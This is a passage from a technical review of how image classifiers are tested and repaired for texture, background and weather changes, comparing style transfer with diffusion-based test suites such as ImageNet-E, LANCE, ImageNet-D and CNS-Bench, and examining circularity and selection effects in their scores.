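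The score is the percentage of errors corrected. Like the failure rate, it counts only pictures that the classifier got right before the pipeline altered them. If $N_{\text{pre}}$ and $N_{\text{post}}$ are the numbers of errors on the altered pictures before and after the repair, the score is

$$\text{errors corrected}=\frac{N_{\text{pre}}-N_{\text{post}}}{N_{\text{pre}}}\times100\%$$

If a repair reduces 60 errors to 42, the score is 30 percent. This is a net figure, so the repair may, for example, have corrected 25 errors and introduced seven new ones. If errors rise from 60 to 66, the score is −10 percent.

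A score of 30 percent means that the repair removed 30 percent of the errors, not that accuracy rose by 30 points. If the 60 errors came from 300 altered pictures, correcting 18 of them raised accuracy on those pictures from 80 to 86 percent. A loss of 0.25 percent allows up to 125 new errors on ImageNet's 50,000 ordinary test images, many more than the 18 the repair removed. Whether such a repair is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier will be used on pictures of wooden wheels.

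A limit on the overall accuracy loss can also miss damage concentrated in a few classes. After an edit that made the classifier treat snowy roads as ordinary ones, Santurkar and colleagues checked the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow. Accuracy on these images fell from 92.27 to 91.05 percent, a loss of three images, which lowers accuracy over the whole test set by only 0.006 points. This loss was small, but a much larger one on snowy pictures could still have stayed within the limit.

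### Editing generalised better than fine-tuning

Editing and fine-tuning both corrected many errors in the class that supplied the examples, even with held-out styles. With only three examples, editing often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning usually caused more errors there than it corrected.

Using more examples tended to help editing in all classes, but it helped fine-tuning only in the class that supplied the examples. Allowing a larger loss of overall accuracy didn't fix this, and fine-tuning often did even worse on other classes. These results fit the explanation that fine-tuning links the new texture to one label.

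Santurkar and colleagues also removed parts of the editing method to see which mattered. Without the rank-one restriction, the edit corrected far fewer errors in all classes, probably because it fitted the few examples too closely. Surprisingly, editing worked better when $S$ covered the whole picture instead of only the concept. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the extra positions help preserve the layer's normal behaviour elsewhere. Another possible reason is that the layer's output just outside the mask also depends on pixels inside it, so an edit limited to the mask leaves some effects of the new texture uncorrected.

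The results above are averages over many concept-style pairs. Santurkar and colleagues show one case in detail, in which they repaired VGG16 for pictures where snow replaces grass. The examples were pictures of English springers, a breed of spaniel.

| | Editing (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 32.89 | 3.12 |
| No change | 59.87 | 85.63 |
| New errors | 7.24 | 11.25 |

Editing corrected the label of a croquet ball that the classifier had called an acorn, although the examples used for the edit showed only dogs. It also introduced errors, such as labelling a unicycle a mountain bike. The only corrections that Santurkar and colleagues show for fine-tuning are on images of two other breeds of dog. Fine-tuning also introduced errors, including labelling a croquet ball a maraca.

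The percentages are described as shares of the test set, but the rounded values suggest a smaller group. They fit 50, 91 and 11 pictures out of 152 for editing, and 5, 137 and 18 out of 160 for fine-tuning. Both methods were tested on the same set, so the totals should match if they included every picture. The percentages probably leave out pictures that the classifier got right both before and after repair. If so, the classifier made about 140 errors before repair, and the net score was roughly 28 percent for editing and −9 percent for fine-tuning.

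### When the repair and the test use the same tool

The evaluation is partly circular because the same pipeline produces both the examples for the repair and the pictures for the test. If the style-transfer network leaves a faint pattern on everything it repaints, a repair could improve the score by making the classifier less sensitive to that pattern, without making it any better at handling real wood or snow.

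Testing with held-out style images doesn't rule this out, because the same network applies those styles. The concern is realistic because much of the loss on restyled COCO pictures came from the processing alone.

A control edit, in which the pipeline restyles each photograph with itself, could help show what a repair has changed. Suppose the classifier makes 60 errors on snowy roads, and also fails on the control edits of 20 of those photographs. If a repair corrects 18 of the 60 errors at random, about six should be among those 20. If 15 of the 18 are, the repair has mainly made the classifier more tolerant of the processing.

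Choosing the settings causes a milder form of the problem. For each concept-style pair, Santurkar and colleagues used 30 percent of the altered pictures to choose the layer to edit and the learning rate, and tested on the other 70 percent. The pictures used for this choice included other classes, altered with the same style image as the examples. The edit needed only three examples, but choosing its settings took many more labelled pictures. This affects the results with held-out styles less, because those styles were not used to choose the settings.

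A stronger check is to test the repair on pictures from a different source. Santurkar and colleagues did this on a small scale, making an edit from one hand-pasted patch of snow and testing it on photographs of vehicles on snow. Later researchers used the same photographs to compare newer repairs.

### Class Vectors

Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, repair a classifier by shifting its internal description of a picture. Near the end of the network, a picture becomes a list of numbers, called its representation, from which the last layer calculates the class scores. A Class Vector is the change in the average representation of a class during training:

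$$\kappa_c=\text{mean}_{x\in c}\,f_{\text{after}}(x)-\text{mean}_{x\in c}\,f_{\text{before}}(x)$$

where $f_{\text{before}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{after}}(x)$ are the representations of picture $x$ before and after training. To make a classifier less sensitive to snow, Kim and Do calculate one vector from snowy pictures of an object and another from ordinary pictures of it. The difference between the two vectors approximates the effect of snow, and subtracting it from a new picture's representation should leave the object.

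Steering applies the shift to the representation each time the classifier runs and needs no training. Weight mapping briefly trains a small part of the network to produce the shifted representation by itself. The table shows the average accuracy on the snow photographs for three sizes of vision transformer.

| Method | ViT-B/16 (%) | ViT-B/32 (%) | ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 55.2 | 53.4 | 60.2 |
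| Retraining | 55.8 | 55.8 | 75.3 |
| DirMatch | 72.0 | 73.9 | 74.6 |
| Class Vector, steering | 69.7 | 72.2 | 71.3 |
| Class Vector, weight mapping | 72.7 | 76.2 | 78.3 |

Weight mapping raised accuracy by about 18 to 23 points. A random vector of the same size, mapped into the weights the same way, reduced accuracy to between 16 and 50 percent, so the direction of the shift matters.

The advantage of weight mapping over DirMatch is much less certain. DirMatch, a baseline that Kim and Do take from the 2021 paper, matches the representation of each example picture separately. Kim and Do used five pictures per class for the repair, which left about 15 in each of seven classes, or 105 in total, for testing. Weight mapping's lead over DirMatch is one to four of these pictures. Accuracy also varied greatly between classes, with a standard deviation of 17 to 21 points after weight mapping.

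The repair also used pictures from all seven classes, so the results don't show whether a Class Vector made from one kind of vehicle would help with others, which was the main advantage of the 2021 edit over fine-tuning. Ordinary retraining caught up when Kim and Do used around 35 percent of the available pictures, so Class Vectors are most useful when data are scarce.

### Repairs by language-model agents

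In newer experiments, language models edit the weights. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) gave agents a few labelled examples and let them inspect and change a classifier without further training. The agents mostly made rank-one changes to the last layer, so their edits resemble those of the 2021 method, but the agents chose the changes themselves. Ropinski and Kranz scored each edit on held-out pictures for success and side effects.

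They also found that training can make a classifier easier to repair. Their method simulates edits during training and penalises the classifier if a simulated edit fails or changes other predictions. When agents had to stop a classifier from confusing two classes, this training raised the net score from 0.46 to 0.79 for GPT-6 Astra and from 0.44 to 0.74 for Claude Opus 5.5. In four of nine settings, standard classifiers were already easy to edit and the extra training added little on average.

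In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy after the edits stayed three to four points below that of the unedited classifier. The 2021 limit was 0.25 percent. Many of these edits would probably have failed the 2021 test, but the tasks are different, so this doesn't show that the older method is better.

Li and colleagues also tested whether an agent would leave a working model alone. They planted faults in vision models, such as colour channels in the wrong order, and mixed in models without faults. The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and edited none of the 21 intact ones. In one comparison, the agent repaired 33 of 48 models, while a simpler script, written afterwards with knowledge of the kinds of fault, repaired 30.

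The 2021 repair benchmark has no equivalent of the intact models, because its filters kept only concepts that caused large drops. A tester could add one by applying the edit to concept-style pairs that the classifier already handles well and counting any new errors.

### Training on restyled pictures

Developers can include restyled pictures in a classifier's training data instead of repairing the classifier after training. This raises its score on restyled pictures, but that score alone can greatly exaggerate the benefit. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on restyled ImageNet did much better on restyled test pictures but worse on ordinary ones.

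In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this circularity by testing on corruptions such as noise and blur. They used AdaIN to restyle some training pictures after paintings, and compared this with TrivialAugment, which applies randomly chosen simple changes to a picture's colours or geometry. The table gives percentage accuracy on two collections of small pictures.

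| Training | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, corrupted | TinyImageNet, ordinary | TinyImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 77.43 | 48.84 | 61.95 | 24.61 |
| Style transfer | 78.94 | 62.27 | 64.21 | 34.82 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.85 | 65.87 | 67.99 | 39.40 |
| Both | 82.09 | 70.10 | 68.10 | 44.41 |

Style transfer improved accuracy on corrupted pictures by 10 to 13 points without reducing accuracy on ordinary ones. TrivialAugment is much simpler and gave larger gains on its own, so the strongest reason to use style transfer is the further 4 to 5 points it adds on corrupted pictures when combined with TrivialAugment. With the chosen settings, the combination made training take nearly three times as long.

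Siedel and colleagues also added pictures from a diffusion model to the training data, which raised accuracy on corrupted TinyImageNet pictures to 48.00 percent. They acknowledge a different circularity in how they chose the proportion of generated pictures. The diffusion model had learned to imitate the original training data, and they took their validation pictures from the same data. This inflated validation accuracy and led them to overestimate how many generated pictures to use.

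Training segmentation models on smoothed pictures is a clear example of a method that does well mainly on its own test. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) measured how much such models rely on shape, using street scenes after a smoothing filter had removed most of the texture. Their "oracle" models, which were trained on pictures smoothed by the same filter, got the highest shape scores. But they lost the most accuracy on ordinary pictures and were the least resistant to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture designed to cause errors.

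Models trained on restyled pictures did better on tests that used neither style transfer nor the smoothing filter. Hamscher and colleagues divided each training picture into random regions and gave each region the style of a different painting. They measured performance on corrupted pictures as a percentage of performance on the originals. This score rose from 27.08% to 53.91% for DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network, and from 32.54% to 57.80% for SegFormer, a transformer.

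Most of the improvement must come from better results on the corrupted pictures. A model can also raise this kind of score by doing worse on the originals, and the restyled training did lower performance there, but a drop of a tenth on the originals alone would raise a score of 27 only to 30.

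## Replacing style transfer with diffusion models

Style transfer can give a road the colour and grain of snow, but it can't bury the kerb, shrink the car or move it to a beach. Diffusion models can attempt all of these because they generate new content instead of recolouring what is there. This also means they can change things the tester wanted to keep.

### How a diffusion model edits a photograph

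A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program mixes a picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step $t$ increases, so the picture gradually disappears. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy picture. If its prediction is $\hat\epsilon$, its estimate of the clean picture is

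$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Suppose $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, a pixel has the value 0.5 and the noise is −1. The noisy value is $0.8\times0.5-0.6=-0.2$. If the network predicts noise of −0.9, its estimate of the pixel is 0.425, close to the true value. To generate a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

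Many networks also take a text prompt, such as "a snowy road". The program then predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference to make the picture match the prompt more closely.

To edit a photograph, the program can add noise up to an intermediate step and then remove it again. More noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the original. To restrict the edit to a mask $m$, the program overwrites everything outside the mask at each step with an equally noisy copy of the original:

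$$x_{t-1}=m\,x^{\text{new}}_{t-1}+(1-m)\,x^{\text{original}}_{t-1}$$

The network processes the whole picture at the next step, so it can adapt the new snow to the car beside it. This usually hides the seam better than pasting the snow in at the end.

Some diffusion models, including the widely used Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed version of the picture. The program can keep the compressed numbers outside the mask unchanged, but the pixels there may still change slightly when a decoder turns them back into a picture.

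Test suites use diffusion models in four main ways:

| Method | What stays fixed | What may change by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Repaint inside a mask | The surroundings, at least approximately | The shape and other properties of the repainted thing |
| Keep the object and rebuild the background | The object's appearance | Anything in the background |
| Edit the whole photograph through its caption | The rough layout | Details anywhere in the picture |
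| Generate a new picture | Only the wording of the prompt | Everything else, since there is no original photograph |

### Keeping the object and rebuilding its background

*ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) changes the background, size, position or direction of real objects. It contains 11 versions of each of 4,352 ImageNet photographs, or 47,872 pictures in total. The photographs came from 373 animal classes and already had object masks.

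They used a measure of complexity instead of a text prompt to control the background. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and complex textures generally need stronger waves. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the transform and $\mathcal{A}$ gives the strength of each wave, the complexity is

$$L_c=\sum|\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{F}(\hat x_0))|$$

At each step, the program adjusts the background to raise or lower this sum, then puts the original object back. To resize an object, the program removes it with an inpainting model, adds a smaller or larger copy, and uses diffusion to blend the copy into the scene.

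As a control, Li and colleagues added noise to photographs and removed it without steering the background. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points. "Small object" means the object covers 5 percent of the picture.

| Classifier | Control | Simpler background | More complex background | Small object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.97 | 7.30 | 13.35 | 21.26 |
| ViT-B | 0.83 | 5.32 | 8.43 | 14.51 |
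| ConvNeXt-B | 0.69 | 3.75 | 4.86 | 9.47 |
| CLIP, without fine-tuning | 4.88 | 11.56 | 15.28 | 25.31 |

On average, more complex backgrounds lowered accuracy by 9.23 points and small objects lowered it by 18.34. Complexity probably explains only a small part of the background drop, because simpler backgrounds also lowered accuracy, by about 6.5 points across the 16 models in the main comparison, even though they should make objects easier to see. The control accounts for roughly 1.6 points, so most of the loss seems to come from changing the background at all.

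In the position test, Li and colleagues shrank every object to 5 percent of the picture before moving it, because large objects have little room to move. ResNet-50 lost 26.46 points after the move, but it had already lost 21.26 from the shrinking, so the new position added only about five.

ResNet-50 labelled 92.69 percent of the original photographs correctly, compared with 77.5 percent for ImageNet as a whole. The suite therefore uses unusually easy photographs, and the drops in accuracy may differ for household objects or crowded scenes. The tool also needs a mask for every object, and its diffusion model had difficulty drawing people.

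The pictures in ImageNet-E are more similar to ordinary ImageNet photographs than the pasted ones in ImageNet-9 are. Li and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features a network extracts from two collections of pictures and is lower when the collections are more alike. The FID was 15.57 for ImageNet-E with random backgrounds and 34.99 for ImageNet-9. Because it describes whole collections, it can't show whether a particular picture is a valid test.

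### Editing the caption first

In the suites described so far, the tester decides what to change. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, left this to a language model. Their program works as follows:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph, for example as a hockey puck on a wooden table.
2. A language model changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the medium, such as photo or painting.
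3. A filter rejects captions that change the class being tested.
4. A diffusion model redraws the photograph to match the new caption.

In the last step, the program finds the noise from which the model reproduces the photograph, given its original caption. It then runs the model again with the new caption but reuses some of the original attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to each other and to the words. Reusing them helps preserve the layout. The program doesn't use a mask, so an edit to the table can also affect the puck.

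The program checks each edit with CLIP, which turns pictures and texts into comparable lists of numbers. If $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, and the edit changes picture $x$ to $x'$ and caption $c$ to $c'$, the agreement between the two changes is

$$\rho=\frac{(E_I(x')-E_I(x))\cdot(E_T(c')-E_T(c))}{\lVert E_I(x')-E_I(x)\rVert\,\lVert E_T(c')-E_T(c)\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that the picture changed in the same direction as the text. The program tries several settings for how long to reuse the attention maps and applies a threshold to this value.

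Prabhu and colleagues tested the method on 15 ImageNet classes, including dog sled and howler monkey, for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on context. They produced about 780 edited pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Reconstructed" pictures went through the diffusion model with their original captions.

| Classifier | Original | Reconstructed | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86 | 79.86 | 74.01 |
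| ViT-B | 85.42 | 85.42 | 79.00 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42 | 85.24 | 81.18 |
| CLIP | 56.25 | 55.90 | 48.27 |

Background edits had the largest effect. Other failures were harder to predict. For example, a ResNet-50 stopped recognising a dog sled when schnauzers replaced the huskies.

Reconstruction hardly changed accuracy, so passing a photograph through the model doesn't explain the drops of 4 to 8 points. However, this control can't detect mistakes in the edits. Prabhu and colleagues asked 15 people to rate a sample of 50 edited pictures. The raters found the original label still plausible for 95 percent. They scored the pictures 4.2 out of 5 for realism but 3.7 for how well they showed the edit. Background edits scored lowest, at 3.3, because the model sometimes changed the wrong region.

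A label error rate of 5 percent could explain much of these drops. If 5 percent of the edited pictures no longer show the class, a classifier that was right on 80 percent of the originals could lose 4 points on those pictures alone, and ResNet-50 lost 5.8 points in total. The sample of 50 is too small to estimate the error rate precisely.

The diffusion model also made changes that the caption didn't mention. When "woman" became "lifeguard" in the caption, the model changed the person's apparent gender and made the person muscular. If a classifier fails on such a picture, the tester can't tell which change caused the failure.

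### Generating the whole picture

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) generates its images with Stable Diffusion instead of starting from photographs, using prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field", "a knitted backpack" and "a backpack made of leather". It pairs each of 113 object categories with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, for almost 62,000 combinations.

A large CLIP model labelled 94 to 96 percent of the resulting pictures correctly, compared with 75 percent of ImageNet photographs. To make a harder test, Zhang and colleagues kept only the pictures that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all labelled incorrectly.

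Graduate students checked the remaining pictures first, and then 679 crowd workers completed 1,540 labelling tasks, with 91.09 percent agreement. The workers could accept a picture if they recognised the object in it or if that object could serve the same purpose as the named one. The second condition is lenient, because a flat piece of metal might work as a spatula without looking like one. The final set has 4,835 pictures, 3,764 of which are for testing backgrounds.

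ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 72.14 percent on ImageNet to 12.00 percent on ImageNet-D, and ResNet-101's fell from 67.66 to 12.64 percent. The often-quoted reduction of "up to 60%" is in percentage points. ViT-B/16 lost 83 percent of its ImageNet accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about pictures, though these models are now old. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell by 16.81 points and LLaVA's by 29.67. The models chose between the correct label and the wrong label that CLIP rated most likely, so guessing would give 50 percent. LLaVA's score of 49.65 percent was therefore no better than chance.

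### Why keeping only failures inflates the drop

The ImageNet-D scores don't show how often a new background makes a classifier fail, because of how the pictures were chosen. Suppose a diffusion model generates 10,000 pictures, and a new classifier labels 9,400 of them correctly. Four other models all fail on the same 200 pictures, and the new classifier is right on only 40 of these. Its accuracy is 94 percent on all the pictures but 20 percent on a benchmark made from the 200. The benchmark measures

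$$P(\text{new classifier is right}\mid\text{all four chosen models are wrong})$$

If classifiers made unrelated errors, the new one would still be right on about 94 percent of the selected pictures. In practice, classifiers learn from similar data and misclassify many of the same pictures, so the score is much lower. A low score shows that the new classifier shares many errors with the chosen models.

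Zhang and colleagues showed the size of this effect by applying the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs, keeping those that fooled the chosen models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs that fooled the chosen models | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 11.09 | 21.90 |
| LLaVA | 79.32 | 41.43 | 49.65 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 65.22 | 71.96 |

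Selection alone lowered CLIP's accuracy by 57 points, without any changes to backgrounds or textures. All three models did even worse on the selected photographs than on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that generated failures carry over to new models about as well as natural ones. The result also means that selection can produce drops as large as those they report, so the drops are not evidence that unusual backgrounds and materials are especially difficult.

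As in other benchmarks built from failures, selection also makes faulty pictures more common, so the human check is especially important for this suite.

ImageNet-D is still useful for comparing models on difficult pictures, though scores for models related to those used to select the pictures need caution. To measure the effect of a new background, a tester would need scores on all the correctly labelled generated pictures and on a control set of the same objects in ordinary settings.

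### Increasing the change gradually

A test with only "snow" and "no snow" can't show whether a classifier fails in light snow or only when snow covers the object. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) therefore varies the strength of each change. It uses generated images of 100 ImageNet classes with 14 changes: eight styles, such as cartoon or tattoo, and six kinds of weather and dust.

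They trained a small addition to the diffusion model's weights for each class and change. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_{\text{change}}$ for the addition, the model uses

$$\theta^*=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{change}}$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the change. At 0, the model draws the object normally, and at 2.5 the object may be deep in snow. The program uses the same starting noise for every strength and switches on the addition only for the last 75 percent of the steps. The first steps mostly determine the layout, so the object keeps roughly the same shape and position.

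Dünkel and colleagues generated 420,000 pictures. Because a strong change can turn the object into something else, they filter the pictures with four checks. Two use CLIP to compare the picture with a description of the class, and two compare it with the unchanged version, using CLIP and DINOv2. They remove any picture that fails at least two checks.

A filter can bias the results by discarding valid but difficult pictures. On pictures labelled by people, a filter based only on CLIP's text comparison removed 36 percent of the valid ones, making the measured accuracy drop too small. The four-part filter removed only 12 percent, and its accuracy curve was closer to the one from human labels. It kept 192,168 pictures, and of the 300 that people checked, three did not show the class.

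The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all 14 changes. The last row shows the share of pictures in which people could clearly identify the change.

| | Strength 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 81 |
| DINOv2, large | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 |
| Change clearly visible | – | 24 | 49 | 76 | 84 |

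Accuracy hardly fell at strength 1, but people could clearly identify the change in only a quarter of those pictures. High accuracy at that strength is therefore weak evidence of robustness to snow or cartoons.

Varying the strength revealed differences that a single average would hide. With the painting style, a basic vision transformer did better than other designs at low strength and worse at high strength. Errors increased gradually as the snow got stronger, while the cartoon style suddenly caused many failures at a strength of about 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may start to label the images "comic book", an ImageNet class. If so, these errors resemble those of a classifier that labels a field "snowfield" after the pipeline turns it white.

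CLIP's small losses may partly reflect the filter. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a description of each class, and the filter uses similar comparisons to decide which pictures to keep. The filter is therefore probably more likely to remove pictures that CLIP would misclassify. Testing on the human-labelled pictures would avoid this problem.

Dünkel and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ten categories from OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs. It correctly classified 68.4 percent of 500 real photographs taken in bad weather. On generated weather pictures of the same categories, its accuracy stayed at about 95 percent up to strength 1.5 and was still above 68.4 percent at strength 3. The gap may exist because the real photographs also contain cropped and partly hidden objects, or because the generated weather is too easy.

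### Repainting one object under its mask

*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines text prompts with masks to edit images. Its test suites, Pascal-EA and COCO-EA, are for segmentation models, so the scores don't apply to classifiers, but the editing method would suit tests of both.

Wrong labels are a bigger problem for segmentation tests than for classification tests because every pixel has a label. If an image editing model is asked to make a bus wooden and also alters the pavement, the pavement's labels can become wrong. Yin and colleagues call such unwanted changes "edits leakage" and found them in several existing editors that don't use masks.

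They reduced leakage by controlling the model's attention. For each position in the picture, attention maps show how strongly each word of the prompt affects it. If $A_j$ is the map of an edited word, such as "wooden", and the sum over $n$ covers all the words, the method minimises

$$L=\left(1-\frac{1}{\sum m}\sum_j m\,\frac{A_j}{\sum_n A_n}\right)^2$$

The fraction is the edited word's share of the attention at each position, and the formula averages it over the mask. If the average share on the bus is 0.3, the loss is 0.49, and if it is 0.9, the loss is 0.01. The program adjusts the picture at each step to lower the loss, then restores the original compressed numbers outside the mask. Another network, ControlNet, uses the original label map to help preserve the outlines.

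To change an object's size or position, the newer method moves the object's own pixels and uses diffusion only to fill the gap left behind. ImageNet-E's method first removes the whole object and rebuilds everything behind it. The newer method therefore generates less of the image, and its images were closer to the originals in a test of both methods.

Yin and colleagues also discarded pictures with poor CLIP scores and excluded regions where a separate segmentation model had an error far above or below its average for that class. People then picked the best pictures. Excluding regions with high error could hide real failures, while excluding those with low error could exaggerate them, so the overall bias is hard to predict.

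The table shows the average IoU of 13 segmentation models, in percent. "Reconstructed" again means the pictures went through the diffusion model unedited.

| | Pascal-EA | COCO-EA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.43 | 44.58 |
| Reconstructed | 83.19 | 43.89 |
| Colour | 80.47 | 41.92 |
| Material | 60.04 | 39.15 |
| Weather | 79.64 | 37.47 |
| Style | 76.15 | 35.59 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that models are most vulnerable to changes of material, but whether this holds depends on the dataset. It clearly holds on Pascal-EA, where new materials lowered scores by 23 points compared with the reconstructed pictures and new colours by less than 3. On COCO-EA, however, changes in weather and style lowered the average more than changes in material did.

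Even with masks, an edit can change more than one property. Asking for wood may also turn an object brown, because wood and brown often appear together in the diffusion model's training data. The small effect of colour edits on Pascal-EA suggests that colour alone doesn't explain the large drop for material edits. The method also produced poor faces, and Yin and colleagues removed pictures of people and animals facing the camera.

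### When style transfer is still the better choice

Yin and colleagues criticise the restyled COCO pictures of Theodoridis and colleagues because the method changes only local textures and the results look highly unrealistic. Both criticisms are fair, but changing only textures is useful when the tester wants to know whether texture affects the classifier. If a classifier fails after a diffusion model has added snowbanks to a road, the cause could be the changed colours, the new shapes or the snow hiding the lower half of the car.

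| | Style transfer with a mask | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Often visibly artificial | Usually better, but with occasional invented or distorted details |
| Control | Changes only pixels inside the mask | Ranges from close control with masks to very little with prompts alone |
| Range of changes | Colours and textures | Also objects, backgrounds, sizes, positions and weather |
| Cost | Hundredths of a second per picture | Seconds per picture, sometimes with extra training |
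| Reproducibility | The same inputs give practically the same picture | Also requires the same random noise, settings and model version |
| Label errors | Mainly when the edit covers the object or defines the scene | Can also occur when the model redraws or omits the object |

The evidence that diffusion is more realistic is good but not uniform. Yin and colleagues compared their edited street scenes with those of Multi-weather, an older suite based on a different kind of style transfer. Diffusion had a lower FID in snow (150.61 against 197.48) but a higher one at night (186.69 against 154.30). They calculated FID against real photographs taken in normal conditions, so a weak edit that barely changes the street could also score well. They did not include the 2021 pipeline.

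Masked style transfer leaves the background unchanged. A tester can ensure the same with a diffusion model by copying the original pixels outside the mask into the model's output, though a seam may appear where the new region meets the original pixels. Without this step, the tester needs a reconstruction control and should also measure changes outside the mask.

Style transfer also avoids the associations that a text-to-image model has learned. Many robustness tests are meant to detect spurious correlations, and the image generator may have learned the same ones. If asked for a cow on a beach, the generator might add a strip of grass, and a classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows could then pass. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that biases in CLIP's training data affect their pictures, so the intended change isn't always what causes a classifier to fail. A style-transfer network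 has also learned from pictures and can leave its own traces, but it takes no text prompt, so the word "wooden" can't also make an object look brown or old.

Diffusion took more than 100 times as long per picture as AdaIN, even before counting training, though this comparison is rough because the hardware was different. Dünkel and colleagues used about 350 hours on graphics cards to generate their 420,000 pictures, or three seconds each, while AdaIN needs 0.018 seconds. Training the 1,400 additions took another 2,000 hours. Newer segmentation models such as SAM 3 can supply masks for either method, so better masks do not favour diffusion.

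To test whether a classifier depends on a surface, such as the look of grass, masked style transfer takes less compute than diffusion and its results are easier to interpret. Diffusion is necessary for questions about size, position or a completely different setting. When both methods can make the change, a tester could apply them to the same photographs with the same masks. If accuracy drops with both, the artefacts of one tool are unlikely to be the cause.

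## Do the failures also occur in real photographs?

A classifier that fails on artificially snowy roads might still do well on real snow. For the changes in the 2021 suite, the direct evidence comes from about 130 real photographs. Broader comparisons, mostly from 2020 and 2021, suggest that synthetic results carry over best when the real change is of the same kind as the synthetic one.

### Why ordinary photographs miss some failures

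Unusual combinations are rare in ordinary collections. The segmentation model that Santurkar and colleagues used found snow in only 246 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, about one in 200. If snow were equally common in every class, the chance that none of a class's 50 test images showed any would be

$$\left(1-\frac{246}{50{,}000}\right)^{50}\approx0.78$$

Nearly four in five classes would then have nothing to test. At the same rate, a tester would need about 4,000 photographs of racing cars to find 20 with snow. The actual number is probably much higher, because people rarely race cars in winter.

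Testing only on the existing snowy pictures can misleadingly suggest that VGG16 handles snow very well. It labelled 92.27 percent of the 246 correctly, compared with 73.7 percent of all the test images. Many of the snowy pictures probably show things that people usually photograph in snow, such as skis, so the snow itself may help the classifier. Its accuracy on them is therefore little evidence of how well it would recognize a school bus on a snowy road.

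Collecting more photographs solves the shortage, but real scenes still differ in several ways at once, and these differences can hide a failure as well as look like one. Suppose snow on the road lowers a classifier's accuracy by 15 percentage points, but people photographing a fire engine in snow tend to stand closer to it, which raises accuracy by 15 points. Accuracy is then the same on snowy and dry roads, and the tester doesn't notice that the classifier depends on the road. Matched originals would reveal this, but ordinary collections rarely contain a picture of the same fire engine from the same spot on a dry day.

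### What real photographs catch

A restyled photograph keeps the original camera position, the pose of the object and anything that hides part of it. The 2021 suite therefore can't test whether a classifier recognises a bus from above or a cat curled into a ball. Real photographs vary in these ways without anyone planning it, so they can also expose failures that no tester thought to look for.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), measured some of these effects by sorting real photographs according to recorded details. One of their collections contains shop fronts from Google StreetView in 20 categories of business. They trained a ResNet-50 on 200,000 pictures taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new type of camera, then changed one detail at a time:

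| Test photographs | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Same countries, year and camera | 27.2 |
| Older camera | 28.6 |
| Taken in 2017 | 27.7 |
| Taken in 2018 | 28.3 |
| Taken in France | 56.7 |

The error rate doubled on French shop fronts, probably because their buildings and signs are designed differently from American ones. Restyling the surface of an American shop front would not reproduce this difference.

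The other collection contains pictures of clothes. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures of medium-sized, partly hidden garments scored 77.6 out of 100 on similar test pictures, but 39.4 on small garments and 41.2 on heavily hidden ones.

Training on restyled pictures, which is meant to make a classifier rely less on texture, helped little. It raised the error on French shop fronts from 56.7 to 59.3 percent. On the clothes, it raised the average score under changed conditions by 2 points, but the score under familiar conditions rose slightly more.

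Sorting photographs by recorded details makes the cause of a failure easier to find than in most natural test sets. But the French photographs show different shops from the American ones, so nobody can check how the classifier would have labelled the same shop in another country.

### Vehicles on real snow

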